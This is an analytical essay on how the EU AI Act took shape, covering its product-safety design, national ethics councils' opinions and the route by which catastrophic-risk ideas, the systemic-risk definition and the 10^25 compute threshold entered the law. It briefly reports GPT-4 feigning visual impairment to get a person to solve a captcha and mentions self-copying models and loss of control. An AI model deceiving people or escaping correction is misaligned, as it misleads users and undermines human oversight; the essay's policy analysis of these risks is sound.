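Most of the proposal dealt with high-risk systems, which it regulated much as EU law regulates toys or lifts. A provider would have to set up a risk-management process, check the quality of its training data, keep logs and technical documents, and design the system so that a person could oversee it. The provider would then confirm that the system met these requirements, attach the CE mark that appears on electrical goods across Europe, and watch for problems after the sale. For most stand-alone systems, the provider would assess compliance itself.

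The expert group's abandoned concerns turn up in the proposal in uneven ways.

| Concern in the December 2018 draft | Treatment in the April 2021 proposal |
|---|---|
| Identification without consent | Partial ban, limited to live identification by police in public places |
| AI systems that hide what they are | Duty to inform people |
| Mass scoring of citizens | Ban for public authorities |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Exemption for systems with only military uses |
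| Longer-term concerns, including self-improving AI | No rule |

The resemblance does not prove that Metzinger's list caused the bans. Chinese experiments with scoring citizens were already notorious, and data-protection law already restricted biometric identification. But the group had direct access to the Commission, and its members had identified these uses in writing more than two years earlier. Metzinger had predicted that ethical debate would hold back binding rules. It may have delayed them, but it did not prevent them. He also came to accept the commercial argument. In a July 2021 interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021), he said that Europe had already lost part of the technology race to the United States and China, and that the basic European idea of using trustworthy technology as a selling point was exactly right.

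The Commission published an impact assessment with the proposal, identifying six problems that the law should solve. Two were about harm, as AI increased both risks to people's safety and the risk of violations of fundamental rights. Another was that authorities lacked the powers to enforce existing law. The other three were economic. Legal uncertainty discouraged businesses, mistrust would slow the adoption of AI, and differing national measures would divide the single market. The six problems did not include loss of human control over advanced AI.

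### Was it a market law?

Troels Krarup and Maja Horst argue in *European artificial intelligence policy as digital single market making* (2023) that the single market gave the EU's AI policy its structure, and they think scholars have paid too much attention to the ethics. In their view, EU officials saw removing trade barriers and securing ethical AI as parts of the same task. They do not claim that the talk of rights was insincere.

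Researchers searched EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of legal documents, and found 1,470 documents in English that mentioned "artificial intelligence" by October 2021. The average was 3.3 a year until 2014, and the total for 2021 was 529. AI appeared together with "market", and even with the narrower "single market", much more often than with "ethics". The researchers also used a clustering algorithm to group the subject keywords that officials had attached to 858 of the documents, based on which keywords tended to occur together. Several of the 15 groups concerned the market, consumer protection or competition.

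A close reading of 27 documents from 2015 to 2021 focused on passages where officials struggled with a contradiction. It found that they described ethics in market terms, such as consent, transparency and consumer rights, and markets in ethical terms, such as prosperity and social progress. In one 2018 paper, the Commission defended privacy as a fundamental right and as a source of trust in the digital economy, and predicted that removing digital barriers within Europe could add €415 billion to the EU's output.

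The word counts are less persuasive than the close reading. EU officials write about the market in documents on almost everything, and Krarup and Horst do not show how often it comes up in documents on other technologies. But close readers who set out to find tensions about the market are also likely to find some.

The Commission based the AI Act proposal on Article 114, which covers the internal market, as it did the other digital laws of the period. It added a data-protection article for the rules on biometric identification. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, and the Charter does not give it one. Officials who wanted to protect job applicants from biased software therefore had to do so through a law regulating its sale.

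A law's legal basis does not reveal its motive, however. In 2003 the EU used the same treaty power to ban tobacco advertising in newspapers, mainly to protect public health rather than the newspaper trade. The EU's highest court had struck down a broader ban in 2000, partly because banning advertisements on ashtrays and parasols did nothing for trade between countries. As the tobacco case shows, even when lawmakers care about something else, this legal basis requires them to choose rules that make it easier to sell across borders, which uniform product requirements do very well.

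Relying on product safety law had drawbacks for the people the proposal was supposed to protect. A toy that is safe in one country is usually safe in another, but whether a hiring program discriminates depends on who applies and how the employer uses the results, which its maker may not know in advance. The proposal also gave people harmed by an AI system no new right to complain. Access Now, which had a seat in the expert group, had already asked in 2019 for firm limits in addition to the guidelines. The rights groups that wrote to the EU institutions in November 2021 objected to a proposal that used the language of rights but placed most of its duties on sellers.

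Bakiner's study of the responses to the proposal is further evidence of disagreement about it, but the responses came too late to explain how the Commission wrote it. Some respondents asked the Commission to cover general-purpose AI as well.

The proposal took its vocabulary from the humanist framing, mostly from the strand concerned with present harms, although the duty of human oversight owes something to the idea of human authorship. The innovation framing gave businesses and governments a reason to accept rules, namely one set of requirements and a reputation for trustworthy products. The legal mechanisms came from single-market law that was decades older than the debate about AI. Advocates of the catastrophic-risk framing had put their concern into drafts in 2016 and 2018, but colleagues cut it down both times. Their absence affected the design, because the Commission classified each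 system by its intended purpose and so left no obvious place for a model that could serve almost any purpose.

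## What did national ethics councils say, and did lawmakers follow them?

Human authorship had only a small place in the Commission's proposal. Its most persistent advocates, the national ethics councils, can only advise lawmakers. The German council published its main report on AI in March 2023, while Parliament was still amending the AI Act, and the French council published its own in June, when the trilogue had just begun. Both reports came early enough to affect the final text.

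### The German test

In October 2020 the president of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, asked the German Ethics Council to examine the ethics of relations between people and machines. The council responded with *Humans and Machines*, which evaluates uses of AI by how they affect human authorship and whose authorship they affect. In the council's press release, Judith Simon, the philosopher who led the working group, said that delegating tasks to machines can affect different groups in entirely different ways. For example, software that rates benefit claimants may save a caseworker hours but leave the claimant with no person with whom to dispute the rating.

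The council applied the test to four fields where one side usually holds most of the power. In medicine, members welcomed software that detects tumours earlier. They wrote that every patient group should have access to any AI tool that careful studies prove superior. They opposed fully replacing doctors, even where staff are short.

Council members accepted tutoring programs for well-defined tasks in schools but opposed replacing teachers. They were collectively sceptical of the current technology for monitoring pupils' attention and emotions with cameras. Some would allow it if studies later showed that it improved learning, while others wanted a ban.

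On public communication, council members blamed the advertising business for much of the sensational content on social media and suggested a public European platform as an alternative. In public administration, they worried about automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it. One of their ideas was that officials might have to justify following the software's advice, rather than justify departing from it as they usually would.

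The council chose not to focus on law because international companies drive much of AI's development and EU legislators were already at work. Its members concentrated instead on how delegating to AI affects people's understanding of themselves. This suited a body of philosophers, theologians, doctors and lawyers, but it gave EU negotiators little to copy. The council mentioned the proposed AI Act only in passing. On the subject of social media, however, its members showed that they could write for legislators, naming specific EU laws and explaining where they fell short.

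### Can a machine have reasons?

The council's argument that machines cannot be responsible starts from a distinction between intelligence and reason. Reason requires intelligence, but intelligence alone is not enough. Software seems to share some of what philosophers call theoretical reason, the ability to gain knowledge, because it processes information and draws inferences. In the council's view, it still lacks judgement because it has no intentions and does not understand a reality beyond language.

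The council listed eight components of practical reason, the ability to decide what to do and answer for it. They include empathy and the ability to weigh conflicting values and control one's impulses. People develop these by living in a body among other people. On this view, a robot nurse would not be kind even if it imitated kindness perfectly.

Functionalists disagree because they hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in a system, whether in a brain or on a chip. The council replied with John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person in a room answers questions in Chinese by following instructions, without knowing any Chinese. Critics have long objected that the room as a whole might understand Chinese even if the person does not. The council did not address this objection in its summary.

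The members added that if machines could bear responsibility, people would have to treat them as persons. The council ruled this out for the foreseeable future. It thus agreed with the experts who had attacked Parliament's idea of electronic persons five years earlier.

If the argument is sound, it settles who is to blame when software causes harm, but it does not show that software cannot cause great harm without anyone's direction. A virus can cause harm without intentions, and the council itself accepted that machines may carry out complex operations that change the world without intending to. But its members also reasoned that because thought cannot be simulated, there is a limit to how far AI can develop. That doesn't follow, because a machine need not think as people do to outperform them.

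### The French committee and talk of general AI

On 20 February 2023 Jean-Noël Barrot, France's digital minister, requested an opinion on generative AI from the National Pilot Committee for Digital Ethics (CNPEN). The committee adopted the opinion, *Ethical Issues of Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023), on 30 June.

The committee saw an old pattern in talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. It wrote that people have tended since the nineteenth century to greet new technologies as either salvation or apocalypse. In its view, the leaders of OpenAI and Google stirred up both hopes and fears by announcing AGI as their goal, and drew attention from concrete problems to "an unattainable but still fascinating horizon". The committee added that this talk helped the companies hold a strong position in international debates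 on regulation.

A company that says it is building something momentous probably does get invited to more meetings, but benefiting from a prediction doesn't make it false. The only direct evidence the committee cited was OpenAI's published plan for AGI. The committee interviewed seven people, including two from Google and one from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, but nobody from OpenAI. Its explanation also fits some of that spring's warnings badly, since Hinton left Google to speak freely and Bengio worked at a university.

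The suspicion has lasted. Plattform Lernende Systeme (2025), a German network of AI experts, judged companies' definitions of AGI to be mostly marketing-driven.

The committee's deeper worry was the speed of adoption. It drew on Hans Jonas, the German philosopher whose work inspired French and European debates on the precautionary principle. Jonas saw the ethical problem as people acting with powerful technology faster than they foresee the results. The committee argued that society takes decades to absorb a new technology, so businesses and public authorities should be careful about how quickly they adopt generative AI.

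Jonas is an odd authority for people who want less talk of apocalypse, because advocates of the catastrophic-risk framing could quote him too. *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) also defends a "heuristics of fear", under which people should give a bad forecast more weight than a good one when humanity's survival is at stake.

The committee came closest to that framing when it discussed emergent behaviours, abilities that appear in large models and surprise even their designers. It gave the example of GPT-4, which pretended to be visually impaired to get an internet user to solve a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep software out. The members called this the illusion of a lie. Still, they expected further unpredictable behaviours and wanted designers to test for them before releasing a model.

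### What reached the AI Act

The French committee wrote numbered recommendations on the AI Act for the negotiators. Some of the two bodies' recommendations resemble articles of the final Act, and others contradict it.

| Recommendation in 2023 | Final AI Act | Match |
|---|---|---|
| French G4: compulsory watermarks in generated content | Article 50: providers must mark generated text, images, audio and video in machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible | Close, with watermarks as one possible method |
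| French G6: open release of models only if designers understand the risks of misuse and apply clear evaluation criteria | Article 53: fewer documentation duties for open models, unless they pose systemic risk | Mostly opposite |
| French G7: high-risk status for marketed foundation models and generative systems | Separate duties for general-purpose models; high-risk status depends on how people use a system | None |
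| French C8: adversarial tests before release, with public results | Article 55: adversarial tests for models with systemic risk, and no duty to publish the results | Partial |
| German: access to the basis for decisions that rely on software | Article 86: a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on most listed high-risk systems | Close |
| German: no analysis of pupils' emotions with current technology | Article 5: ban on inferring emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons | Close |
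| German: examine whether officials should justify following the software | No equivalent | None |

The watermark requirement is the rule most likely to reflect French influence. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not require providers to watermark their output. The committee asked for such a requirement during the trilogue. Both the committee and the legislators wanted the marks to be robust, and interoperable so that any checking software could read them. Alexei Grinbaum, one of the committee's three rapporteurs, had co-written a paper on the ethical need for watermarks in 2022.

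However, "robust" and "interoperable" are ordinary engineering terms. China had required labels on synthetic content since January 2023, and in July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House they would develop watermarks or something similar. EU legislators would probably have written the rule without the committee.

The committee did not get its way on G7, even though it had access to officials. It interviewed France's national AI coordinator and Emmanuelle Legrand, a magistrate who managed AI projects at the economy ministry and also contributed to the opinion. Less than five months later, the French government was arguing for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on foundation models. On open models, legislators eased the rules for developers where the committee had wanted conditions.

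Others had made the German recommendations that match the Act first. The EU's data-protection authorities called in June 2021 for a ban on AI that infers emotions, and the Commission had already addressed automation bias in its proposal. The Act's recitals cite the Commission's expert group but no national ethics council. Councils may have spoken with lawmakers privately, but neither the timing nor the wording of any article points to a particular council.

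### Portugal and Denmark

The white paper on AI in health care from Portugal's National Council of Ethics for the Life Sciences (CNECV) came too late to change the AI Act. A working group held debates and hearings before writing it, according to CNECV's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The council launched the paper on 7 May 2024, after the European Parliament had approved the Act. The launch programme, CNECV's *Inteligência Artificial (IA)* (2024), included a talk on the path from ethical reflection to the European regulation. The white paper could still guide Portuguese hospitals in using AI.

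Denmark has a separate council for data ethics, Dataetisk Råd, which works closer to everyday government. In 2024 it decided to study the errors that generative AI makes when public authorities use it, and later made eight recommendations to authorities and politicians. In spring 2025 the council examined AI in health and welfare. It used that work to answer a government consultation on AI in elder care, welcoming the plan for a clear legal basis but asking for thorough ethical reflection. Answering a consultation is a more promising way to influence a law than writing a general treatise, because the officials drafting the law have asked for comments.

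### Loss of control in 2025 and 2026

The German Ethics Council met with a new membership in January 2025 to choose its next subjects. Its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025* (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2026), lists five proposals, from which members picked long-term care and neurotechnology, meaning devices that read or influence the brain. The other three concerned pregnancy, the end of life and the extent of state regulation, and none of the five was about AI in general.

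The German Ethics Council returned to software in June 2026, after Bundestag president Julia Klöckner asked about a social media ban for minors. Its *No blanket social media ban for children and teenagers* (2026) rejected a new minimum age and urged legislators to extend the protection of minors to chatbots and image generators.

In France, a permanent digital ethics committee, the CCNEN, replaced the pilot committee in 2024. *Interfaces cerveau-machine et autres neurotechnologies numériques* (2026), its joint report with the older bioethics council, the CCNE, recommended banning invasive brain devices outside medicine.

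Members of councils from across Europe met in Copenhagen in November 2025 and agreed on the National Ethics Councils Forum's *Statement on Ethical Responsibility towards a Value-Based European Digital Sovereignty* (2025). They wrote that digital systems "are not mere tools", because they help determine how people behave, and that efficiency and market forces alone cannot guide them.

None of these publications is about people losing control of advanced AI. Bodies with other mandates have come closer to that subject. The Norwegian Board of Technology's *Superintelligence, Power and Human Rights* (2025) presents scenarios for 2030 in which companies, states, global institutions or a mixture of actors control AI that surpasses the most capable humans. *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Society* (2026), from Ireland's National Economic and Social Council, describes a public debate that swings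 between AI as a cure for every problem and AI as an existential risk.

Part of the reason is the councils' mandates. German law directs the country's council mainly towards the life sciences, and parliament sometimes sets its agenda. The council's philosophy may matter more. It holds that only people can act, so the danger it sees is that people will give control away, which it discussed in 2023. Members mentioned the dystopian idea of "algocracy", in which software rules over humans, and warned societies against depending so heavily on AI that a technical failure would leave them helpless. Some safety researchers also worry that people will gradually give up control. The council did not consider the possibility of an AI system that resists correction.

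### No American counterpart

The United States has no national ethics council for AI, but Congress once gave an ethics body more leverage than the German or French councils have. In 1974, after the Tuskegee syphilis scandal, Congress created a national commission on research with human subjects and required the health secretary to publish reasons for rejecting its recommendations. The commission finished its work within a few years, and presidents then set up a series of temporary bioethics commissions. The last, under Barack Obama, ended in January 2017, and Trump and Biden each completed a term without replacing it.

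Congress also ordered the creation of a National AI Advisory Committee, which first met in 2022. The commerce secretary chose its members, who included executives from Google, Amazon and IBM. The committee advised on competitiveness and jobs as well as ethics. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are independent, but they usually take up a question when an agency or Congress pays for a study. White House staff wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, so its influence depended on how much weight each president gave it.

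The German council has a firmer position. The government and the Bundestag each nominate half of its members, who serve for four years and may choose their own subjects (Deutscher Ethikrat, *Infobrief*, 2026). By contrast, when the German-speaking councils met in Berlin in May 2026, no members came from Austria, because nobody had appointed any for more than a year.

The European councils changed little in the AI Act, so the lack of an American council probably explains little of the difference between EU and US law.

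### How the councils' view of AI's limits has fared

The predictions about AI's limits have held up poorly. In July 2026 France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, wrote in *Avis 26-A-05* (2026) that AI agents can now reason, plan and coordinate other agents with relative autonomy. The authority has no reason to promote AGI. An international panel under Yoshua Bengio found that AI's capabilities had continued to increase, according to DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026). In *AGI Preparedness zur nationalen Priorität machen* (2026), Germany's digital industry association, Bitkom, called AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier. Bitkom represents companies that sell AI, so the French committee's suspicion applies to it.

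The French committee was wrong to call general AI unattainable, and nothing since 2023 has supported the German council's inference that software without a body must hit a limit. The French committee was more careful about model size, writing that larger models would not necessarily perform better. Later progress has indeed depended on better training methods as well as scale.

The French committee also described three things that users project onto chatbots: knowledge, emotions and moral qualities. Its dismissal of knowledge as an illusion now looks weakest, because a system that can plan and carry out a long task has knowledge in every sense that matters to the person relying on it. But better performance cannot settle whether a machine has emotions or moral qualities. The German view that only people can bear responsibility also stands. It matters more now that agents do more, because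 somebody still has to answer for an agent's mistakes, such as paying the wrong supplier.

Better AI most weakens the case for the German council's rule that software should support people without replacing them. Members defended the rule in medicine partly by arguing that replacing doctors would endanger patients' well-being. If a system working alone diagnoses more accurately than a doctor working with it, that argument fails for diagnosis. The rule would then rest on patients' need for a person who listens and takes responsibility. The council recognised that need too, but did not say how much accuracy it would give up to meet it.

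## How did catastrophic risk enter the EU AI Act?

None of the national ethics councils asked lawmakers to guard against AI that escapes human control. Yet the final AI Act has a recital about models that copy themselves and an article that sets duties for companies that build the most capable models. Negotiators agreed on both around the end of 2023. Earlier drafters had first overlooked general-purpose AI, then exempted it, then covered it only when it was part of a high-risk use. Some of the people who pressed for wider coverage feared catastrophe, but many did not.

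### From silence to a partial duty

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems by intended purpose, so a model that could write, translate and answer questions fell outside the high-risk rules until a company put it to a listed use, such as screening job applicants. That company would then be responsible for meeting the requirements. The Commission mentioned "pre-trained models" in a recital, but asked their suppliers only to cooperate "as appropriate". Cornelia Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* explains that officials mostly had narrow models in mind, each built for one task such as classifying images. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared fitting newer AI into this scheme to forcing a square peg into a round hole.

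The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on extreme risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology, noticed the gap within months. It published its response to the Commission, the *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), on 4 August. According to a literature note on the paper, FLI wanted the law to cover all of AI's risks, including future ones, protect fundamental rights better and do more for European innovation. Its example of a troubling model was GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, which often linked Muslims to violence in its output. FLI asked for an assessment of all of a system's intended uses and its foreseeable misuse. It also warned that AI can damage a society while barely harming any individual, as when campaigners aim political messages at small groups of voters.

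An organisation best known for its concern with human survival thus based its argument largely on bias and elections. Six days later the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge posted its own response, *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021), which welcomed the proposal.

Slovenian officials wrote the first compromise text in November 2021, when Slovenia held the Council's rotating presidency. They added an article that excluded general-purpose AI from the law unless someone combined it with a high-risk application. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the recital, where the officials described these systems as "able to perform generally applicable functions" and concluded that they "should not be considered as having an intended purpose".

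In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*, Risto Uuk (2026) calls the Slovenian draft "the earliest hint that the use-case structure had a gap". Uuk leads FLI's European policy work and, according to his author's note, helped shape the rules on general-purpose AI and systemic risk, so he writes as a participant. He is right that the Slovenian officials recognised that general-purpose AI needed separate treatment, but he omits that this treatment was an exemption.

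France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed course. In a working paper (Council of the EU, 2022), French officials added three articles on general-purpose AI and redefined it as systems that providers intend to perform generally applicable functions. Providers would have to meet some of the high-risk requirements if their systems were used in high-risk settings.

Shrishak and Uuk (2022) still found the protection inadequate in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof*. Kris Shrishak worked for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, so a civil-liberties group and a catastrophic-risk group were arguing together nine months before FLI's open letter of March 2023 publicly divided the two camps.

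National ambassadors sent ministers the final version of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) in a note dated 25 November. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later, and ministers adopted the text on 6 December. ChatGPT therefore cannot explain why the Council's text covered general-purpose AI, and the dates support Uuk on this point.

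But the Council's rule was weak. Governments disagreed about the details and left them for the Commission to decide later, and a provider could avoid the duties by excluding high-risk uses in its terms. The rule also did not address catastrophic risk. If a model could help someone design a pathogen, its maker would have had no duties because of that ability, since weapon design was not on the list of high-risk uses.

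The definition changed with nearly every draft:

| Draft | What it covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | No definition | Suppliers of pre-trained models should cooperate |
| Slovenian presidency, November 2021 | Systems "able to perform generally applicable functions" | Exempt unless part of a high-risk application |
| French presidency, May 2022 | Systems "intended by the provider" to perform such functions | Some high-risk requirements |
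| Council, December 2022 | The same, usable "in a plurality of contexts" | Some high-risk requirements, details postponed |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Foundation models, "trained on broad data at scale" and "designed for generality of output" | Duties for every such model, whatever its use |
| Final Act, 2024 | Models with "significant generality", "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" | Duties for all, and more for models with systemic risk |

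The shift from what a provider intends to what a model can do mattered a great deal for catastrophic risk. No company intends its chatbot to help build a weapon, so a law based on intended purposes could hardly cover that risk. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, point out that the final definition is very general and will need interpretation, but its flexibility may have attracted legislators.

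### The pause letter and Parliament's article

Parliament worked more slowly than the Council, so its members had time to react to ChatGPT. On 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published an open letter, known as the pause letter. Its signatories, among them Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, which no major laboratory did. They warned of propaganda, lost jobs and "loss of control of our civilization". They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause, and regulators to track "large pools of computational capability".

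The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on a well-known critique of language models replied to the letter within days, arguing that its imagined dangers drew attention away from harms companies were already causing.

Twelve members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led the work on the AI Act, replied on 17 April. They found some of the letter alarmist but shared its main concern, and they promised rules written for foundation models, the large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Benifei and Tudorache had already circulated a first draft of duties for general-purpose AI in mid-March, about a week before the letter, which probably brought them more attention and support.

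Parliament's committees approved Article 28b on 11 May 2023, and the full Parliament followed on 14 June. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) reprints the text. The article required providers of foundation models to work with independent experts to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy. Providers also had to check their data for bias, limit energy use and give usable instructions to firms that built on their models. Companies offering generative AI had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data as well.

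Parliament's text would have required providers to achieve "appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity". Most of these terms could come from any engineering standard, but "corrigibility" is a technical term among researchers who worry about losing control of AI. Since a 2015 paper by researchers at MIRI and a colleague, they have used it to describe a system that lets people correct it or shut it down. Parliament did not define the word, and members may have meant only that developers should be able to fix mistakes. The word is absent from the final Act.

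In 2023, the Council of the EU compared its position with Parliament's and found that both aimed to share responsibilities more fairly between the companies involved. The Council's negotiators wanted to regulate general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses, and to let the Commission adjust the requirements. Parliament put the duties directly into the law and applied them to the model, before anyone had built a product with it.

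### Three arguments for one article

Gebru had attacked the pause letter, but she and the organisation that published it both wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI. In 2023 she helped lead a policy brief from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, with experts from AI Now, Mozilla, Yale and her own institute, DAIR. More than 50 people and organisations signed the brief, opposing any exemption for general-purpose AI and calling for the law to cover a wide range of technologies.

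Their case rested on harm that had already happened. AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that campaigns on automated decisions, backed the argument that these models had caused "demonstrated and wide-ranging harms" and could pass their flaws on to the products that companies build with them. A biased model might distort decisions in recruitment, lending and welfare at once, even if it isn't especially advanced.

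Another argument was that a small firm building a recruitment tool on another company's model cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model, so it could not comply with a law that put every duty on it. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) cited a warning from ALLAI, an organisation for responsible AI, that excluding general-purpose systems risked stifling innovation. Concern for innovation was therefore a reason for more regulation, as long as it fell on the largest companies.

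Brakel and Uuk (2023) made the catastrophic-risk argument most clearly in a *FLI Position Paper* written for the negotiators in July. They warned that AI could help non-state groups develop chemical, biological and cyber weapons cheaply, and that "technical alignment failures" could lead models to do harm by accident. They wanted the law to cover systems that plan and act as well as those that write, and they mentioned chemists who had adapted a language model to synthesise molecules. In this argument, the danger depends on the model's capability, because one group with a sufficiently capable model could cause a catastrophe, whereas a biased chatbot does most damage when it has many users.

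Brakel and Uuk used all three arguments within a few pages. They discussed anti-Muslim bias, weapons, fabricated answers and the costs for small firms, and compared AI with commercial aviation, where strict rules had accompanied both growth and fewer deaths. This was sensible lobbying because it gave almost every party a reason to agree, but it also makes it nearly impossible to tell which argument persuaded any given legislator. Gstrein and colleagues cite Kai Zenner, an adviser to the conservative MEP Axel Voss, who said Parliament's approach was meant to address problems such as language bias early, before a model goes into many products. His explanation is much closer to AI Now's reasoning than to the pause letter's.

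### What became of the extinction sentence

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. It came too late to influence Article 28b, which the committees had approved 19 days earlier. On 13 September Ursula von der Leyen read the statement to the European Parliament in her State of the Union speech. She proposed an international panel to assess AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel, and presented the AI Act as a blueprint for the rest of the world. She did not ask legislators to add extinction to the Act, and the word does not appear in the final law.

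Negotiators wrote about "systemic risk" instead. Recital 110 begins with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health and safety, and then turns to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. Legislators next listed the dangers to which "international approaches" had drawn attention, and much of this passage has a traceable origin:

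- The phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" comes from the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed at a British summit on AI safety on 1 November 2023.
- The items on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, on hacking and on models that copy themselves closely follow a code of conduct that the G7 countries issued two days earlier.
- G7 officials had adapted much of that list from the promises that seven American companies made to the White House in July.

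Recital 110 therefore drew on diplomatic texts rather than on the extinction statement. Those texts in turn drew on a list that AI companies had accepted. The disasters in the recital are also smaller than extinction, the largest being a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city", an entire field of activity or an entire community.

Article 3(65) contains the binding definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the products that other companies build on the model. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market. In the December 2023 version that Kutterer analysed, that impact had to result from both the model's reach and actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. In the final text, either is enough. This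 matters for catastrophic risk because a dangerous model with few users might not have counted under the earlier wording.

Article 51 sets out which models carry this risk, and Article 55 lists what their providers must do, including adversarial testing and assessing and mitigating "possible systemic risks at Union level". Lawyers can apply these terms, but they could not apply "extinction", because nobody can test for it. A company can test whether its model helps a novice make a nerve agent, and an official can check the test. Keeping bias and disinformation in the recital also gave rights advocates in Parliament less reason to object to a tier of rules for advanced models.

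The term "systemic risk" came from finance. After the 2008 crisis, EU legislators defined it as a threat of disruption to the financial system as a whole, and in 2022 they used it again in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the AI Act uses it badly. In finance the concern is how failures spread between institutions, whereas Article 3(65) of the AI Act ties systemic risk to the high-impact capabilities of individual models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so discrimination or false answers from a smaller model seem not to qualify, however many people they affect. Kutterer makes a similar criticism and calls the definitions tautological.

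The criticism is logically sound, but the Act's narrow definition of "systemic risk" makes more sense as a translation of the catastrophic-risk framing. Advocates of that framing cared about new and severe dangers from the strongest models, and a weapon can kill many people without a chain of institutional failures. Legislators adopted a term associated with contagion and used it mainly to mean severe harm.

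### Why 10^25 operations?

Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold measures the total computation used in training, which Kutterer mistakenly describes in a footnote as computing speed. Providers can contest the classification, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

The idea of a computation threshold came from AI governance researchers. Kutterer traces it to the Centre for the Governance of AI and to a July 2023 paper on regulating "frontier" models, which gave 10^26 operations as an example of a simple rule. The paper's argument was that computation correlates with a model's ability and, unlike ability, is known before anyone tests the model.

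In October, *RCG Position Paper* (Bas, 2023) urged EU negotiators to create a separate class for frontier models that could pose "severe risks to public safety", starting at 10^24 operations. Bas wrote on behalf of Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a group that works on global catastrophic risks. He also argued that a rule for a handful of companies could be stricter because it would spare smaller developers. On 30 October, President Biden's order set a threshold of 10^26 operations.

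The Future Society, a non-profit that advises on AI governance, reported that the negotiators were considering figures anywhere between 10^21 and 10^26. It counted the models that companies had built at the upper end of that range:

| Threshold | Models above it, December 2023 | Estimated investment for a model at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 10, from six companies | €61 million |
| 10^25 | 2, from OpenAI and probably Inflection | €234 million |
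| 10^26 | None | €1,993 million |

The count was uncertain because companies often kept the figures secret. Bas had found seven models above 10^24 two months earlier. But the effect of each option is clear. The Future Society put GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so 10^25 was the highest power of ten that would include it. The Commission explained the choice similarly in December, saying that the threshold covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The negotiators had set the threshold at the level of the most advanced products on the market, close to the limit that the pause letter's signatories had proposed.

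It is less clear who picked the number. Parliament, the Commission and Spain, which then held the Council presidency, agreed on it in the trilogue. Kutterer reports that the Commission guided this part of the deal and that the Spanish presidency circulated the compromise text on 7 December, but neither she nor Uuk says who chose the number. France, Germany and Italy had resisted binding rules on foundation models that autumn, and a threshold that would apply to American companies first probably made the deal easier for the three governments to accept.

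The day after the negotiators reached their deal, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) called the rules for systemic-risk models fairly comprehensive but the threshold too high, since it covered only GPT-4, perhaps Gemini and one or two others. The Future Society preferred a threshold of 10^24. It estimated that complying with Parliament's stricter article would cost about €824,000 for a model at that level, or 1.34% of the investment, including five extra staff on San Francisco salaries for three months. The estimate leaves out delays and legal disputes, which companies tend to fear more than salaries. Even several times that cost, however, would have been small compared with the price of the chips.

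Neither side had evidence that dangerous abilities begin at any particular amount of training computation. Bas warned that some narrow systems, such as models for drug discovery, carry serious risks with far less computation, and that better algorithms would make old thresholds obsolete. He wanted officials to combine computation with other benchmarks and update the figure regularly, and the final Act allows both. By July 2024 developers had officially reported only one model in the EU above the threshold, Inflection-2, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), while outside estimates also put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 above it. A year later Hacker and colleagues wrote that the threshold was already under scrutiny for revision.

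### Did the warnings produce the rules?

The order of events is compatible with influence, but not in every case. FLI's response came before any draft that dealt with general-purpose AI. The pause letter came before the committee vote on Article 28b but after the first proposals for it. The extinction statement could have influenced only the negotiations after June 2023, which added systemic risk to the law.

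The wording is better evidence, because the references to self-copying models, loss of control and "corrigibility" are so specific that somebody must have borrowed them from people who worked on advanced AI. Brakel and Uuk had also written of "systemic harms to society as a whole", and Article 3(65) includes harm to "the society as a whole". That similarity is weaker evidence, because the DSA had already made systemic risk a familiar phrase in Brussels.

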